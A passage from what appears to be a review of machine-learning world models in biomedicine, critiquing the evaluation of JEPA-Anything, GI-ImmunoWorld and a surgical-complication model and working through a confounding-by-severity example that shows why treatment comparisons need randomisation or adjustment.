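Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-Anything*, apply one embedding method to cells, patients, robots, molecules and weather. It splits the target embedding $z$ into parts, $z^{(k)} = P_k^\top z$, and a separate branch of the predictor handles each part. For gene perturbations, the target is the difference between the embeddings of perturbed and unperturbed cells, and the model splits its 512 numbers into four parts of 128. Extra losses keep the parts from overlapping and from becoming constant. If the matrices $P_k$ are exactly orthogonal, then

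$$\sum_k \lVert \hat{z}^{(k)} - z^{(k)} \rVert^2 = \lVert \hat{z} - z \rVert^2$$

so the split doesn't change which errors the prediction loss penalises. Any benefit has to come from the separate branches and the extra losses.

| Model | Pairs and single genes (Norman data) | Single genes (Adamson data) |
|---|---|---|
| scGPT | 0.631 | 0.905 |
| Cell-JEPA | 0.787 | 0.937 |
| JEPA-Anything | 0.814 | 0.942 |

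These figures are correlations with gene activity after perturbation, the score that can reach 0.98 even when a model predicts every change in the wrong direction. The comparison leaves out the no-change, average and additive baselines. JEPA-Anything may well be better than the other two models, but the results don't show that it would beat the simple methods Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used.

An analysis of the model's embeddings suggested combining IL-18, an immune signalling protein, with a drug that blocks the protein CD73. In laboratory tests on liver tumour samples from patients, the combination killed more tumour cells than either treatment alone, and experiments in mice also supported it. This shows the method can suggest a useful experiment. To estimate how often its suggestions work, researchers would have to test many of them alongside suggestions from simpler methods.

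### Models of tumours and patients

Khosravi and colleagues describe diffusion models that take a brain scan and a treatment plan and generate a series of scans showing how the tumour might progress. A doctor could compare the generated scans for two plans, but a realistic scan of a shrinking tumour doesn't show that the treatment would shrink it.

*Deep Generative Model of Macrophage Immune Response for Hepato-intestinal Tumor Therapy Optimization* (Zhou, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents GI-ImmunoWorld, a model that predicts how the immune cells around a tumour will respond to treatment. An encoder compresses gene activity, tissue images and clinical records into 64 numbers, and a decoder reconstructs the data from them. A transformer predicts how the 64 numbers will change under a given treatment. A planner uses the cross-entropy method, which is also used in robot planning, to search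 for treatments with a high predicted response and few side effects.

The data came from 2,847 patients with five kinds of cancer. Most patients with gene data had only one tumour sample, and the team set aside the 89 patients with repeated biopsies for testing. The model therefore had to learn how immune cells change over time largely from indirect evidence, such as later scans. Given one patient who responded and one who didn't, it ranked the responder higher 84.7% of the time, compared with 69.2% for conventional markers.

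Zhou and colleagues also studied 156 patients for whom, they report, the model and the doctor disagreed. Of the 78 who received the model's choice, 47.4 per cent responded, compared with 28.2 per cent of the other 78. The patients were not randomly assigned, and the researchers acknowledge that selection may explain the difference. They also say the doctors reviewed the model's output, which is hard to reconcile with all the data coming from existing public collections. The result is therefore very weak evidence that the model's advice helps.

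*Beyond static risk scores* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that predicts surgical complications and compares ways to prepare patients for surgery. On its main dataset, the model had a 0.883 probability of ranking a patient who had complications above one who did not, compared with 0.861 for the best of 14 other methods. Removing the treatment information lowered the model's result only to 0.868, so most of its accuracy came from information about who was ill rather than about what treatments do.

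The model's suggestions matched 76.2 per cent of the decisions that preceded good outcomes. The paper states that this figure doesn't estimate clinical benefit. For example, if doctors gave the usual treatment to 76 per cent of patients and it had no effect on outcomes, a model that always recommended it would match 76 per cent of the decisions that preceded good outcomes.

### When sicker patients get the stronger drug

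Suppose a hospital has treated 1,000 patients, half of them with severe disease. Its doctors gave a strong drug to most of the severe cases and a standard drug to most of the mild ones.

| Patients who recovered | Strong drug | Standard drug |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 225 of 450 (50%) | 15 of 50 (30%) |
| Mild cases | 45 of 50 (90%) | 360 of 450 (80%) |
| All | 270 of 500 (54%) | 375 of 500 (75%) |

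The strong drug is better for both groups, but the last row makes it look 21 points worse. A model that receives the drug and no sign of severity will learn that row. The effect of choosing a drug for everyone is

$$p(\text{recovery} \mid do(\text{strong})) = 0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.70$$

$$p(\text{recovery} \mid do(\text{standard})) = 0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.55$$

so the strong drug is really 15 points better. A planner that trusted the model would give everyone the standard drug, and recovery would fall from the present 64.5 per cent to 55 per cent.

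Testing on new records from the same hospital would favour the wrong model over the one a doctor needs. For patients on the strong drug, a forecast of 54 per cent has an average squared error of 0.248, while the correct answer about the drug's effect, 70 per cent, has an error of 0.274. Vallée argues more generally that accuracy under past medical practice is not enough for a model that compares treatments.

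Predicting embeddings instead of scans doesn't remove the bias. A generator trained on these records would show recovery in 54 per cent of its scans after the strong drug and 75 per cent after the standard one. An embedding predictor would learn the same two mixtures of outcomes, or an average of each. If an early scan reveals how severe the disease is, both kinds of model could use it to learn the right effects. But a tokenizer or an embedding can lose a small tumour, which would bring the bias back.

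Even partial information about severity may not be enough. Suppose doctors judged severity correctly by examining patients, but the only measure of severity in the records is a blood test that classifies 80 per cent of patients correctly. Among patients with a high test result, 51 per cent recover on the strong drug and 65 per cent on the standard one. Among those with a low result, the figures are 62 and 79 per cent. The strong drug still looks about 15 percentage points worse, and collecting the same data from more patients of the same kind wouldn't change that.

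### How to find the true effect

The most reliable solution is to assign treatments at random. If a coin flip determines which of the 1,000 patients get the strong drug, each group will contain about 250 severe and 250 mild cases. About 350 of 500 will recover on the strong drug and 275 of 500 on the standard one, matching the true recovery rates of 70 and 55 per cent. A generator and an embedding predictor could both learn the correct average effect from these records.

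Without a randomised trial, researchers can adjust for severity with the calculation that gave 70 and 55 per cent above. As with the robot recordings, this works only if the records contain everything that affected both the choice of treatment and the outcome, and if each kind of patient had some chance of getting each drug. Researchers cannot confirm from the records alone that they include every such factor. Only 50 severe patients got the standard drug in this example, so chance could easily shift their 30 per cent recovery rate by 10 points.

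Cell biologists are in a better position because they decide which cells receive which perturbation. They can still introduce the same bias by accident, for example by processing all the cells given one drug on Monday and all the untreated cells on Tuesday. In their review of virtual cells, Li and colleagues warn that such differences between batches can be mistaken for biological effects when the records are incomplete. PerturbBridge and PerturbJEPA reduce this risk by comparing treated cells with untreated ones from the same batch or plate.

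A model that recommends treatments also needs a prospective test, in which researchers fix the model and record its predictions before treatment begins. For GI-ImmunoWorld, researchers could compare the model's recommendation with the doctor's choice for each patient. When the two differed and both were medically acceptable, they would randomly assign the patient to one of them. If the true response rates in the two groups were 47 and 28 per cent, a trial with about 100 patients per group would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.
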